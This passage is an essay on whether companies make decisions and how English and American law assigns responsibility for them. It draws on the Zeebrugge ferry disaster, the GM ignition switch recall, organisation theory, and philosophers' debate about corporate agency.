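# Whether companies decide, and how the law assigns responsibility for their decisions

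## What is a company, and what does it mean to hold one responsible?

A company is an organisation that the law treats as a person. It can own property, make contracts, sue and, in many countries, stand trial for a crime. People also say that a company decided to close a plant or hid a defect, though directors, managers and staff took every step. Philosophers dispute whether the company itself decides, acts or deserves blame in such cases, or whether "the company" is just a short way of referring to those people. Courts and legislatures have instead had to settle who pays, or stands trial, when a company's business does harm. The sinking of a British ferry in 1987 raised both questions, and lawyers and philosophers have used it in their arguments ever since.

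### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the night of 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. The assistant bosun, whose job was to shut them, was asleep in his cabin. Water flooded in and the ship capsized, within two minutes according to the Los Angeles Times report *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* (October 1990). The official death toll is 193, of whom the public inquiry had confirmed 188 (Marine Accident Investigation Branch, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, 2015).

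Mr Justice Sheen, who led that inquiry, blamed management as well as the sleeping crewman. No single person at the operator, P&O European Ferries, was responsible for safety. Sheen held that everyone concerned in management shared responsibility for its failure, and he found a "disease of sloppiness" that ran through the company from top to bottom. The Independent's *When Tragedy Strikes, Who Is to Blame?*, a newspaper survey of British disasters, reports that the inquiry also criticised managers for delegating poorly.

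An inquest jury then returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases, and in June 1989 the Director of Public Prosecutions charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. The Law Commission, the public body that proposes reforms to English law, describes the court proceedings in detail in *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996). The company first argued that it could not commit manslaughter, because the old legal writers had defined homicide as the killing of one human being by another. The trial judge, Mr Justice Turner, rejected this argument. He said those writers had worked when nobody considered whether companies could be criminally liable, so their definitions did not exclude it.

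The case then failed on the evidence. After 27 days, Turner told the jury to acquit the company and five of the seven individuals, including the captain. Prosecutors dropped the charges against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant bosun.

Turner's reasoning about the individual defendants depended on whether the risk was obvious. Under the law of the time, the prosecution had to prove that each defendant either gave no thought to an obvious and serious risk that the ship would sail with its doors open and capsize, or saw the risk and ran it anyway. The risk had to be obvious to a prudent mariner, since a layman knows nothing of how ferries work. Several masters from the company's own ships testified that the danger had never occurred to them. Their evidence helped the prosecution show that nobody in the company had thought about the risk, but not that a prudent mariner would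 have. The prosecution needed outside witnesses to show that. Witnesses from other shipping lines described the precautions they took on their own ships, but none of them criticised P&O's system as an obvious danger.

The case against the company failed because the case against its people failed. Turner applied the rule, then settled in English law, that a company has a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to embody it has one. He also refused to combine the smaller faults of several people into one large fault. The Law Commission doubted that combining them would have saved the prosecution. If no witness saw the danger, the attitudes that Sheen condemned may have been common across the industry.

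### What a company is in law

The New South Wales judge Ashley Black (2016), in *Development of Corporations law*, identifies two key features of a corporation: it is a separate legal person from its shareholders, and its shareholders have limited liability. The classic authority on separate personality is the House of Lords' 1896 decision in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*. Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer, had sold his business to a company in which he held almost all the shares and his wife and five children held one each. The company failed, and its liquidator tried to make Salomon pay its debts. The Court of Appeal sided with the liquidator, in judgments that described the company as a myth and a fiction. The House of Lords reversed that decision, and Lord Macnaghten held that the company was "a different person altogether" from the people who subscribed for its shares, even if the same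 man ran the same business and took the same profits as before incorporation.

Limited liability is a further rule about who bears a company's losses. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, plus anything they still owe on them, but the company's creditors cannot pursue them for the rest. English law also permits unlimited companies, which are still legal persons but whose members must cover the debts if the company fails.

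A legal person can act only through human beings, so the law has to identify who may act for it. Shareholders mostly may not. A casebook on Open Casebook explains that shareholders do not run American companies, although people like to think they do. Their main powers are to elect the directors and to vote on a few large matters. *The Delaware Way*, published by the state where many of the largest American companies have their legal home, mentions major transactions that need the consent of stockholders as well as the board. Everything else falls to the board of directors. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board either manages the company or directs those who do. British law does much the same through each company's articles, its internal constitution. Under the standard set, the *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Shares*, the directors may exercise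 all the powers of the company. Shareholders can give them orders only by special resolution, which takes a three-quarters majority.

Directors hold this power together. By default, under *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, they decide by majority at a meeting or unanimously without one, and either kind of decision is a resolution. A director who disagrees with a resolution has no individual authority to do something else. The board can delegate its powers to a committee or to one person, and it can allow that person to delegate further. Officers hold senior posts, such as chief executive or finance chief, and their duties come from the board or the company's bylaws, as in the Delaware Code's *§ 142. Officers* (2023). Officers give employees their authority through contracts, job descriptions and standing instructions.

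Suppose the board of a ferry line decides to open a new route and tells the managing director to arrange it. She appoints a fleet manager, who writes standing orders for the ships' masters. A master relies on those orders when he assumes that someone on the car deck has shut the doors. Each of these people acts with authority that comes from the board, though the board may never have discussed the doors.

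### Four senses of "responsible"

In the simplest sense, being responsible for something means having caused it. The open doors were responsible for the flooding in the same way that a gale is responsible for a fallen tree. The assistant bosun's sleep was also a cause, as was the lack of any check that would have caught it. Being responsible in this sense doesn't imply that anyone did wrong.

Having to answer for something is different from being responsible for it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has used this case to argue that a company can be to blame where its people are not, calls the former accountability. The accountable person is the one who "carries the can". Parents may have to answer for what their teenager does, though they did not do it and could not have prevented it. Pettit argues that it takes much less to justify making someone accountable than to justify holding them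 responsible. A chairman who resigns after a disaster may be accepting only accountability.

Responsibility, in Pettit's strict sense, means deserving praise or blame for the good or bad one has done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what it is to be responsible, which is usually about moral agency, from the question of what a person is responsible for, which concerns particular past actions. A gale cannot be responsible because it is not a moral agent. The ferry's captain, David Lewry, clearly was one, and his lawyer addressed the second question after the trial by saying that Lewry had relied on procedures that had proved safe on 60,000 crossings. For a company, even the first question is difficult, because it is unclear whether a company is the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

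Legal liability, finally, is whatever consequence the law attaches, and lawmakers can attach it because someone caused harm, held a certain position, or was at fault. Much confusion about the ferry comes from mixing up these senses of responsibility. When Sheen wrote that all concerned in management shared responsibility, he meant that they were at fault. Turner had to rule on liability for one particular crime, and for that, small faults by many people were not enough.

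### Civil, regulatory and criminal liability

Forms of liability differ in who brings the case, what they must prove and what happens to the loser. In a civil case the injured person sues, has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and normally wins money. A company can lose even if its directors were not at fault, because an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. For example, careless work by signal engineers led to the Clapham rail crash of 1988, in which 35 people died. The British Rail Board admitted liability and paid compensation that reached £1 million in some cases, according to The Independent. Most of the claims over the *Herald* also ended in settlements.

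Regulatory liability arises when a business breaks the rules that a statute or an agency sets for its trade. The British government wrote more of these rules after Zeebrugge. In Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament, the transport secretary lists the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 and eight sets of statutory instruments. The broader Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires an employer to run its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not endanger the public. A breach is technically a crime in Britain, but the prosecution does not have to prove that anyone intended harm or even noticed the danger, and the usual penalty is a fine. British Rail was charged under this Act after Clapham, but nobody was charged with manslaughter.

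The same split appeared after a train crash at Southall in west London killed seven people in 1997. The train operator was fined £1.5 million under the 1974 Act for what the sentencing judge called "a serious fault of senior management", according to a Court of Appeal judgment on BAILII, an online law library. The driver was the only employee prosecuted, and the manslaughter charges against him were dropped.

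The law requires more for serious crimes such as manslaughter. The state prosecutes, it must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction is a public statement that the defendant did wrong. The prosecution must also usually prove *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that a given crime requires. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom the Law Commission quotes at the start of its report, thought that every civilised penal system requires more than the outward act to justify punishment, at least for serious crimes. Murder in English law requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. For other crimes knowledge is enough, or recklessness, which usually means seeing a risk and taking it unreasonably. Manslaughter by gross negligence is a borderline case, since a person can commit it through extreme carelessness. In the Southall case, the Attorney General's lawyer argued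 that no evidence about the defendant's state of mind was necessary.

Judges long doubted that a company could have a state of mind. Lord Denman, in the 1840s, reasoned that a corporation had no social duties and so could not have a "corrupt mind". Turner, surveying the next 150 years of cases, found that the courts had come to ascribe minds to companies, at first tentatively and then with confidence. Once they had done so, he wrote, they still had to settle how to ascertain a company's state of mind and impute it.

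### Two questions

An imputed state of mind is one that a court counts as the company's by applying a rule. Whether the company has a mind or makes its own decisions is a separate question, and the ferry case shows how much the two answers can differ.

Whether P&O European Ferries was really an agent did not settle its legal responsibility. Even if it was, and its slack organisation was its own wrongdoing, as Sheen's language suggests, Turner would still have had to direct an acquittal, because the rule he applied required a guilty individual. Parliament had to pass the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 before a jury could consider how the organisation itself was run. If the company was nothing more than its directors, managers and crew, it would still have owed compensation to the bereaved. Salomon's company could owe debts without anyone supposing that it had thoughts,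 and Parliament can impose fines on the same basis, because the company has the money or because its managers will then take more care.

A conviction would not have shown that the company had decided anything, either. The first English company convicted of manslaughter was OLL Ltd, in 1994. It was a one-man company, and its guilt followed automatically from its managing director's. He had done all the thinking in the case, so a philosopher who believes that only people decide could consistently accept the verdict.

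The questions are connected when it comes to blame. A court can order compensation without blaming anyone, but a manslaughter verdict condemns the defendant, and people who want a company convicted usually want it condemned as well as made to pay. If a company cannot deserve blame, a manslaughter verdict against it is in effect a fine with a harsher name, and lawmakers have to justify it by its consequences. If a company can deserve blame, the acquittal of P&O may have let a wrongdoer go, even if Turner read the law correctly.

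## How are decisions made inside large companies?

The law traces a company's acts back to its board. Researchers who study organisations usually start with something a company did, such as keeping a faulty part on sale, and ask whose choices produced it. Most of the leading answers date from the 1940s to the 1970s. They seldom trace the act to the board, and some leave it doubtful that anyone chose it.

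### Premises, routines and bargains

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, treated a decision as a conclusion that a person draws from premises. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he divided these into premises of fact (this part costs a dollar) and premises of value (the launch must not slip). Superiors usually set targets, write procedures, train people and control who gets which information, and leave their subordinates to draw the conclusion. Subordinates accept most of these premises because they don't have time to work everything out themselves.

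In the ferry example, the master decides to sail, but he takes the premise that someone has shut the doors from the fleet manager's standing orders, and he is trying to keep to a timetable that another manager wrote. Simon concluded that almost no decision in an organisation belongs to one individual, whoever signs it. On his account, several people each contribute part of the decision, so there is no need to suppose that the company has a mind of its own.

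Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) assumes that individuals have goals but groups do not. It describes a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and suppliers who want different things and never fully settle their differences. Each department pursues its own target, and managers attend to conflicting targets one at a time, so they seldom have to confront the conflicts. Staff follow standard procedures and look for something new only when a target is missed, and then they search close to where the problem appeared. Cyert and March wrote a computer program of a department store's pricing rules, and it predicted about 95% of the ordinary prices in their test to the penny. The store's buyer set the prices, but whoever made the rules, perhaps years before, had largely determined them.

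The political scientist Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, compares three models of how governments make decisions, which people have since applied to companies. The rational actor model treats a government as one person who has aims and picks the best means to them, as in the sentence "Moscow decided to put missiles in Cuba". The organisational process model treats what a government does as the output of many units following their routines. Soviet crews built the missile sites in Cuba to the layout they used at home, and nobody had weighed up whether it suited Cuba. The familiar layout helped American analysts recognise the sites from the air, although the Soviet leaders wanted secrecy. In the governmental politics model, officials with different posts and stakes bargain with each other. Each official decides what to push for, but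 the result may be something that none of them wanted at the outset, so it is hard to say that any of them decided it.

"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" (1972), by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, describes organizations such as universities, where members are unsure what they want, don't know which methods work, and drift in and out of meetings. People bring whatever problems and favourite solutions they have to a meeting, as if throwing them into a bin. In the paper's computer simulation, problems and participants moved between choices that each took a certain amount of effort to make. Participants did not usually reach a decision by solving a problem. They often made a choice quickly, before any problem had become attached to it, or made it after the problems had moved to another choice. The minutes of a meeting can then correctly record a decision even though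 nobody has decided anything about the problem. The simulation cannot show how common this is in real firms, and most companies have a firmer chain of command than a university does.

### How boards vote

If Simon is right, directors should mostly receive proposals that other people have already shaped. Boards seldom let outsiders check this, but the finance researchers Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach obtained the minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government holds a large stake. Their paper, *What Do Boards Really Do?*, uses a year of minutes from each company, from the period 2007 to 2009. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the same title gives the number of companies as nine. It counts 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, at companies with a few dozen to more than 10,000 employees.

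In the board meetings Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied, directors disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3% of the issues they discussed. They were given only one option on 99% of issues, and about two thirds of the issues concerned supervision rather than business choices. But they asked for more information on 8% of issues and took some initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or didn't vote with the chief executive, which is why Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach call boards "active monitors".

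Directors disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3% of the time, but this may understate their influence, because a chief executive who expects a fight can drop or change a proposal before the meeting. Minutes are also written for the record, and the companies studied were state-controlled and may not be typical. It is more telling that directors were given only one proposal on 99% of issues. Someone had already chosen among the alternatives before the directors met, and they could veto the proposal but had little other choice.

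A later study by Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao (2016) covers ordinary listed companies in China, where researchers can see how individual independent directors voted. Directors who had more of their careers left to protect were more likely to dissent, and dissenters later gained more board seats elsewhere. What directors stand to gain or lose therefore seems to affect how they vote, as we would expect from Allison's bargaining model.

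### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors began recalling small cars whose ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could knock the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the module that fires the airbags shut down too. Some people at GM had known for more than a decade that the key slipped.

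GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. He told the Senate that his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). The other main account is the statement of facts that GM accepted when it settled with federal prosecutors, attached to the Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

GM specified that turning the ignition key out of "run" should take at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque. The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 repeatedly measured less. The supplier warned that a fix might strain other parts of the switch, delay production and raise costs. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge, replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to "maintain present course". The switch went into the Saturn Ion in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004. According to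 Fortune (2014), Valukas's team could find nobody else at GM who had known that the part was below specification. According to the prosecutors' statement, however, "certain GM engineers" knew before production that the switch slipped. The statement also cites an internal report of July 2001 that noted the weak plunger inside it.

GM received complaints of stalling almost at once. In November 2004 its staff opened the first of six engineering inquiries into the problem, and in March 2005 they closed it without action because no fix was "an acceptable business case". One rejected change, to the head of the key, would have cost less than a dollar a car. A presentation to one committee that month listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which involved the switch itself, according to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). That committee included engineers from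 across the vehicle so that someone would notice if a fault in one system affected another, but none of them connected the key to the airbags.

GM's engineers had classed stalling as a nuisance, reasoning that a driver could still, with effort, steer the car to the side of the road. Valukas thought that everything else followed from this classification, and wrote that the problem got less attention "once so defined" (MPR News, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014). It is reasonable to argue about the cost of fixing a nuisance. The Cobalt's performance manager objected that losing steering and brakes was a safety problem and that GM should fix it whatever the price, but he lost the argument. In Simon's terms, his colleagues reasoned sensibly enough from the false premise that stalling was only a nuisance.

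A separate group at GM investigated faults in cars already on the road. In summer 2005 it also concluded that the ignition switch was not a safety issue, so GM only sent dealers a bulletin offering an insert for the key. The group's senior manager had the word "stall" kept out of the bulletin to avoid attracting the safety regulator's attention. As a result, dealers who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. Only about 430 customers ever received the insert.

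In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch for new cars but kept the old part number, which made the cause of the crashes harder to find. Investigators later saw that the crashes clustered in older models but could not tell why. When they asked DeGiorgio whether anything had changed, he said no. Fortune reports that he told Valukas's team he did not recall making the change. However, GM's own records included the change, and a March 2007 note about another inquiry mentions it.

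Crash claims went to GM's legal department, so its lawyers saw the pattern early. An engineer who worked with them had been tracking Cobalts with failed airbags since 2007. By early 2011 some of the lawyers knew that several cases involved an "anomaly" in the ignition, and that July they took the unusual step of calling a meeting with the investigators. The investigator assigned to the case had done little by the following March. Two weeks after a second meeting, engineers visiting a salvage yard noticed how loosely a Cobalt's key turned, and sent a colleague to a bait shop for a fish-weighing scale to measure it. By May 2012 tests with better instruments had confirmed the cause. At a lawyers' meeting in July a new recruit asked why there had been no recall. Colleagues answered that the engineers were still working on a fix, and the recruit concluded that the legal department had done all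 it could.

### Why nobody ordered a recall

GM had a written procedure for recalls. Investigators took a suspected defect to a weekly meeting of three officials, who could send it to a review committee. The committee made a recommendation to three vice presidents, and only they could order a recall. The law gave GM five working days to report a known safety defect, but this duty fell on the company, not on any employee. Nobody could report a defect until the vice presidents had voted that there was one.

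From spring 2012 the people who knew about the switch kept it out of this procedure. They met "offline" under a series of senior managers with the title of Executive Champion. They wanted a cheap fix that would appeal to customers, enough parts in stock, and a full explanation of why later cars were safe. DeGiorgio's decision to keep the old part number prevented them from giving that explanation until April 2013, when a lawyer for the family of a woman killed in Georgia confronted him with X-rays of the two switches. The matter did not reach the first formal meeting until November. The three vice presidents asked for more study on 17 December and voted for a recall on 31 January 2014, about 20 months after the deadline.

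GM's directors had little part in this. *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle* (Huddleston, 2014) cites an anonymous source's claim that the board never received the internal reports on the switch. Board members and officials told the New York Times that directors rarely discussed vehicle safety, according to ABI's summary, *GMs Board Is Seen as Slow in Reacting to Safety Crisis*.

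Valukas found no cover-up. He described a company in which the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" without anyone being able to say who had decided, as quoted in *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) by NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors. The prosecutors, by contrast, charged GM with a scheme to conceal the defect from its regulator and so buy time to manage the news. The difference is close to Allison's contrast between routine and the rational actor, but the dates partly reconcile the two accounts. The record until 2011 mostly shows engineers who did not understand their own cars, while the record after spring 2012 shows people who understood the problem and waited.

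There is also reason to be careful with Valukas's report. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* complained that he had interviewed nobody about the original choice of a weak switch over a safer one. In a letter to him, the Center called the report in effect a corporate defence against criminal charges. Valukas and two colleagues at his law firm later represented GM in its settlement with prosecutors.

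### The toll and the penalty

GM at first linked 13 deaths to the ignition switch and had acknowledged 15 by September 2015. The count of 15 covers only crashes in which the switch may have kept a front airbag from firing. GM's compensation fund, which an outside lawyer ran, accepted far more claims. Bloomberg's *GM to pay $900 million after probe* (2015) reports at least 124 deaths and 2.59 million recalled cars.

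GM forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor. In return, prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution on two charges, concealment and wire fraud, for three years and then drop them if GM complied with the agreement. The regulator had separately imposed its maximum penalty of $35 million. Fifteen employees left the company and five others were disciplined, according to GM (2014). Those dismissed included a vice president for regulatory affairs. At a June 2014 hearing, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Representative Diana DeGette objected that Valukas had not named anyone in high leadership as responsible for the system's failures.

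Prosecutors charged no individual. Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a safety defect, so prosecutors had to rely on general laws against fraud and deceiving the government, which require proof of a knowing deception. The chief prosecutor, Preet Bharara, told reporters, "We apply the laws as we find them," according to Courthouse News.

### Accountability sinks

The economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for a system that hands decisions over to a complex rule book or set of procedures, so that nobody can trace a mistake to its source (publisher's summary in Progressive Geographies, *Dan Davies, The Unaccountability Machine*, 2024). In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, Davies adds that the system must also stop the response of the people affected from changing how it operates. For example, a hotel guest's room might not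 be ready because a distant manager cut the cleaning staff. The clerk can offer a voucher, but the guest's complaint never reaches the manager.

Much of the GM story fits this pattern. Crash victims complained, but their claims went to lawyers who could settle a case but not order a recall. Drivers complained to dealers, who could not find the bulletin. Employees called avoiding responsibility the "GM salute", in which a person crosses their arms and points outwards at everyone else. A witness described it to Valukas, in a passage quoted by the car news site GM Authority (2014).

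In the last two years, though, the delay came from GM's staff rather than its rules. The recall procedure named the three people who had to decide, but staff kept the problem with the switch from them. Several mistakes can also be traced to particular people. One engineer approved the switch and did not change the part number, one manager struck out the word "stall", and three vice presidents postponed the vote in December 2013. Outsiders could trace all this afterwards, once they had subpoenas or 41 million documents to search. Feedback from the victims also eventually reached GM through the Georgia lawsuit. GM was therefore at most a partial accountability sink. It hid the people responsible for years, and by the time investigators found them, each could point to something that he or she had not known or had no power to do.

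*The Unaccountability Machine* (Davies, 2024) also makes a stronger claim, that a corporation is not conscious but can take decisions "completely distinct from the intentions" of the people in it. GM is a fair test of that claim too. Nobody there seems to have intended that drivers should go on dying for ten years, but the cars stayed on the road. Davies could call this GM's decision, while Cyert and March, who denied that collections of people have goals, would have had reason to call it an outcome that nobody decided.

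## Is "the company decided" more than shorthand?

GM left cars with a faulty switch on the road for a decade. Whether GM decided to do so depends partly on what "GM decided" means. On the plainest reading, it is shorthand for a statement about people who worked at GM, and a longer sentence could name them instead of the company.

### Adding up the members

The British philosopher Anthony Quinton gave this reading its best-known form in the 1970s. On his account, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. Philosophers call this the summative view, because it treats a group's belief or decision as the sum of its members' beliefs or decisions. Quinton called talk of groups with minds "plainly metaphorical" (quoted in Moen 2023, *Groups as fictional agents*).

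This account works reasonably well for crowds and electorates but badly for companies. Almost nobody who worked for GM in March 2005 had heard of the ignition switch, let alone decided against changing it. The obvious fix is to count only the people with authority to decide. Moen finds an early version of this idea in the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a group can speak only through a representative, and that if the representative is an assembly, the voice of the majority counts as the voice of all. Company law treats boards in much the same way.

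But even people with authority don't make a decision just by privately holding the same opinion. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert imagined a college whose food committee and library committee have the same members. All of them think the students eat too much starch. The food committee has taken that view, but the library committee has no view about starch. Likewise, directors who find over dinner that they all favour a merger have not yet decided to merge the company. Someone who thinks "the company decided" is shorthand can allow for this by expanding it to say that the authorised people voted for the merger in the authorised way. But then we need to know what makes a way of voting authorised, and whether explaining that requires referring to the company again.

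### French's argument

The American philosopher Peter French thought that "the company decided" is more than shorthand. Hasnas (2012) describes French's paper *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) as the start of a back-and-forth debate. French wanted to show that a company can have intentions of its own. He accepted that if a company's intentions were just its directors' intentions under another name, nothing would distinguish a company from a mob.

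He took his test of agency from the philosopher of action Donald Davidson. Davidson held that a single event has many true descriptions, and that a person can do something intentionally under one description but not under another. Hamlet stabs a man hiding behind a curtain, thinking he is the king, but the man is Polonius. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain, but he doesn't intentionally kill Polonius. Both descriptions are of the same stabbing, and on Davidson's view Hamlet is the agent of Polonius's death because the stabbing was intentional under at least one description.

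A company passes this test if some event is intentional under a description that has the company as its subject. French therefore needed a rule for getting from descriptions of people to descriptions of a company, and he found it in what he called the corporate internal decision structure. This consists of an organisation chart, which sets out the posts in the company and who answers to whom, and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's. According to *Corporate Moral Agency*, a set of lecture notes on his paper, French compared the chart to a list of chess pieces and the rules to the moves that each piece may make.

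Some recognition rules concern procedure, such as who has to vote, and others concern policy, meaning the company's settled aims and its general beliefs about how to pursue them. French argued that when people in the right posts follow the procedure, we can truthfully redescribe what they did as the company making a decision. When the decision also carries out company policy, we can add that the company acted for its own reasons, or in French's words that the cause was "a corporate desire coupled with a corporate belief". French concluded that companies are "full-fledged moral persons", with the rights and duties that persons ordinarily have.

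### A vote on a ferry route

Suppose the ferry line's board has three directors, and a majority at a properly called meeting can commit the company. Years ago the board adopted a policy of opening any route that would pay back the cost of its ships within ten years. The freight department now forecasts that a new route would pay back its ships in eight. Anna believes the forecast and votes yes. Ben doubts it but votes yes because he owes the managing director a favour. Carla votes yes because the port authority has bribed her.

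All three directors vote to open the route, and we can describe this in several ways. "Carla earned her bribe" is true, and she did so intentionally. "The ferry line decided to open the route" is also true, because the directors hold the right posts and followed the procedure. The ferry line also has a reason. It wants routes that pay back within ten years, because that is its policy, and it believes this one will, because its staff gave the board that forecast. Only one of the three directors, Anna, acted on that reason. French used a similar case, in which Gulf Oil executives vote to join a uranium cartel and one of them has taken a bribe. He argued that the executive answers for the bribe, but that Gulf Oil itself joined the cartel.

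Both parts of the structure matter. If the three directors had raised their hands over dinner, they would have skipped the procedure, and the ferry line would have decided nothing. If they vote at a proper meeting to buy Carla a villa, they follow the procedure, but no policy of the ferry line gives it a reason to buy the villa. On French's account, the company therefore does not buy it for reasons of its own.

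An individualist will say that Anna, Ben and Carla decided, and that the policy and forecast are just documents other people wrote. French's best answer is that naming people leaves something out. A bribe, a favour and a forecast explain the votes to open the ferry route, but they don't explain why the staff will go on to buy ships of a certain size, or why the board would probably have opened the same route with three other directors. The policy explains both. This shows that the policy matters, but not that a company has desires.

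### Written rules and working rules

Danley (1980), in *Corporate Moral Agency: The Case for Anthropological Bigotry*, objected that charts and procedures don't reflect how companies really make decisions. A structure that did would merely record what people do, so we couldn't use it to identify which of their acts are the company's.

In the GM recall, whether the company decided to wait depends on what counts as its decision structure. If the structure is the written recall procedure, which staff bypassed from spring 2012, GM decided nothing about the switch until its officials put it on the agenda in late 2013. If the structure includes the "offline" meetings, GM was deciding to wait all along. But then any habit of the staff, however improper, would seem to count as company procedure.

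A defender of French can reply that unwritten rules are still rules. Speakers of a language follow its grammar without a book, and they also notice and correct mistakes, so the grammar is both a practice and a standard. Customs in a company can work the same way. GM's offline meetings had a succession of appointed leaders, and staff treated them as the proper place for the problem, but no custom at GM called for an engineer to change a part and keep its old number. *A Kantian Approach to Corporate Moral Agency* (Schäckermann, 2006), a thesis that defends French, accordingly discusses informal decisions separately from formal ones. The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it makes French's test less tidy, because the organization chart doesn't show which customs are rules and someone has to judge.

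Danley also argued that if the charter is part of the structure, no company could ever act illegally, since an unlawful act would fall outside what the charter permits. This is less of a problem, because French's recognition rules refer to the policies a company actually follows, and those can be unlawful whatever its charter allows.

Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, raises a different worry about organisation charts. He imagines drawing one up for a company made up of himself, the reader and the politician Boris Johnson, who don't know one another. He writes policies that allow him to commit a crime, then paints graffiti on Pasadena City Hall. Nobody would say that the three of them painted it. A document binds people only if they have some suitable connection to it, and Strudler argues that French never says what that connection is.

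French could say that the chart has to be in use. Strudler's chart is a sham because nobody follows it, whereas the ferry line's staff do order ships when the board votes for a route. Strudler would ask why following a chart, perhaps only for the wages, should make anyone part of the agent that decided. That objection concerns who belongs to the company. It is weaker against the narrower claim that the ferry line made a decision, because that claim doesn't require the ship's cook to have helped make it.

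French's later wording ties corporate acts to people "in the employ of a corporation". Strudler tests it with the example of Gustav, who trims trees as a Volkswagen employee until the company fires him and hires his new firm to trim the same trees. Under French's wording, Gustav's trimming apparently stops being Volkswagen's act when he becomes a contractor, although he does the same work under the same direction. Strudler finds this arbitrary.

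I think the example shows less than it seems to. Volkswagen decided to have its trees trimmed in both cases, and we can trace that decision through its procedures whoever does the cutting. Gustav's contract only affects whether the cutting also counts as something Volkswagen did. The same puzzle arises when a person hires a builder. A man who decides to have a wall built may say that he "built" it, and nobody takes his loose use of the word as a reason to doubt that he can make decisions.

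### French without desires

French himself gave up part of the 1979 argument. By the mid-1990s he had dropped Davidson's view that an intention is a desire combined with a belief, and adopted the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that it is a commitment to a plan. On Bratman's view, someone who intends to fly to Rome on Friday stops weighing alternatives and fits other arrangements around the trip. French also stopped calling companies moral persons and called them moral actors instead.

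The change helps French because he no longer needs to show that a company has desires in order to show that it has intentions. It is natural to say that a ferry line has a plan, even though it is odd to say that it wants anything. Its timetables, budgets and ship orders all have to fit the decision to open the route, and they will constrain directors who join the board next year. But Strudler's objection still applies, because the phrase about people in a company's employ comes from French's 1996 account.

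### "As if" it decided

Plans may not be enough either. Danley had complained that French used "intend" in a new sense while claiming to use the ordinary one. He argued that if a company intends things in the new sense, so do plants and machines, including chess-playing computers. He preferred to think of a company as a machine that people design and operate, and he wanted moral concern directed at the operators.

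Manuel Velasquez, an American business ethicist, developed this complaint over two decades. In an earlier paper he argued that a company cannot act intentionally because the bodies that carry out its plans are not its own. *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (Velasquez 2003) adds that believers in corporate agency misunderstand "as-if" intentionality. When people call a dry lawn thirsty, they mean only that it behaves as if it were. Saying that a ferry line intends to expand could be the same kind of remark.

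Unlike a dry lawn, a policy contains words with a meaning, and staff read them, argue about them and act on them. But a map also has meaning, which comes from the people who draw and read maps. If the ferry line's policy means something only because Anna and her colleagues understand it, then the understanding is theirs. Velasquez also accuses his opponents of a mistake related to the fallacy of division, the error of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of each part. A heap of stones can weigh a ton though no stone in it does, but it would be a mistake to infer that the weight belongs to something other than the stones. Similarly, a decision that belongs to no single director might still belong to the directors together.

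Interpretivists reject the contrast that Velasquez relies on. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that to have beliefs and desires is simply to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He included chess computers. We can predict a good program's next move by asking what a player who wanted to win would do, whereas tracing the circuits would take far too long. Deborah Tollefsen has applied this idea to organisations since 2002. An investor may correctly predict that an airline will match a rival's fares on a busy route without knowing who at the airline sets them. If such predictions work well enough across many situations, then on this view the airline does want to keep its passengers, and there is no further fact about whether it *really* wants to.

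That sets a low bar for agency, and interpretivists disagree about how much more to require. On most versions of the view, an interpreter need not examine a company's staff, just as she need not examine a person's neurons. Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, argues that this leads to mistakes. He thinks our main evidence for what a company believes and intends should be what the members involved believe and intend.

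The GM case supports him. For ten years, GM looked from outside like a company that knew about a danger and preferred paying claims to fixing it. We have to look at what its engineers believed to learn that hardly anyone there understood the danger for most of that time.

A sceptic may ask what the company's beliefs add if we have to discover them through its members' beliefs. Corver can answer that evidence for a thing is different from the thing, as a burglary is different from the footprints even if a detective learns of it entirely from them. That reply would be more convincing if the company's intention explained something that the members' intentions did not.

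### Useful fictions

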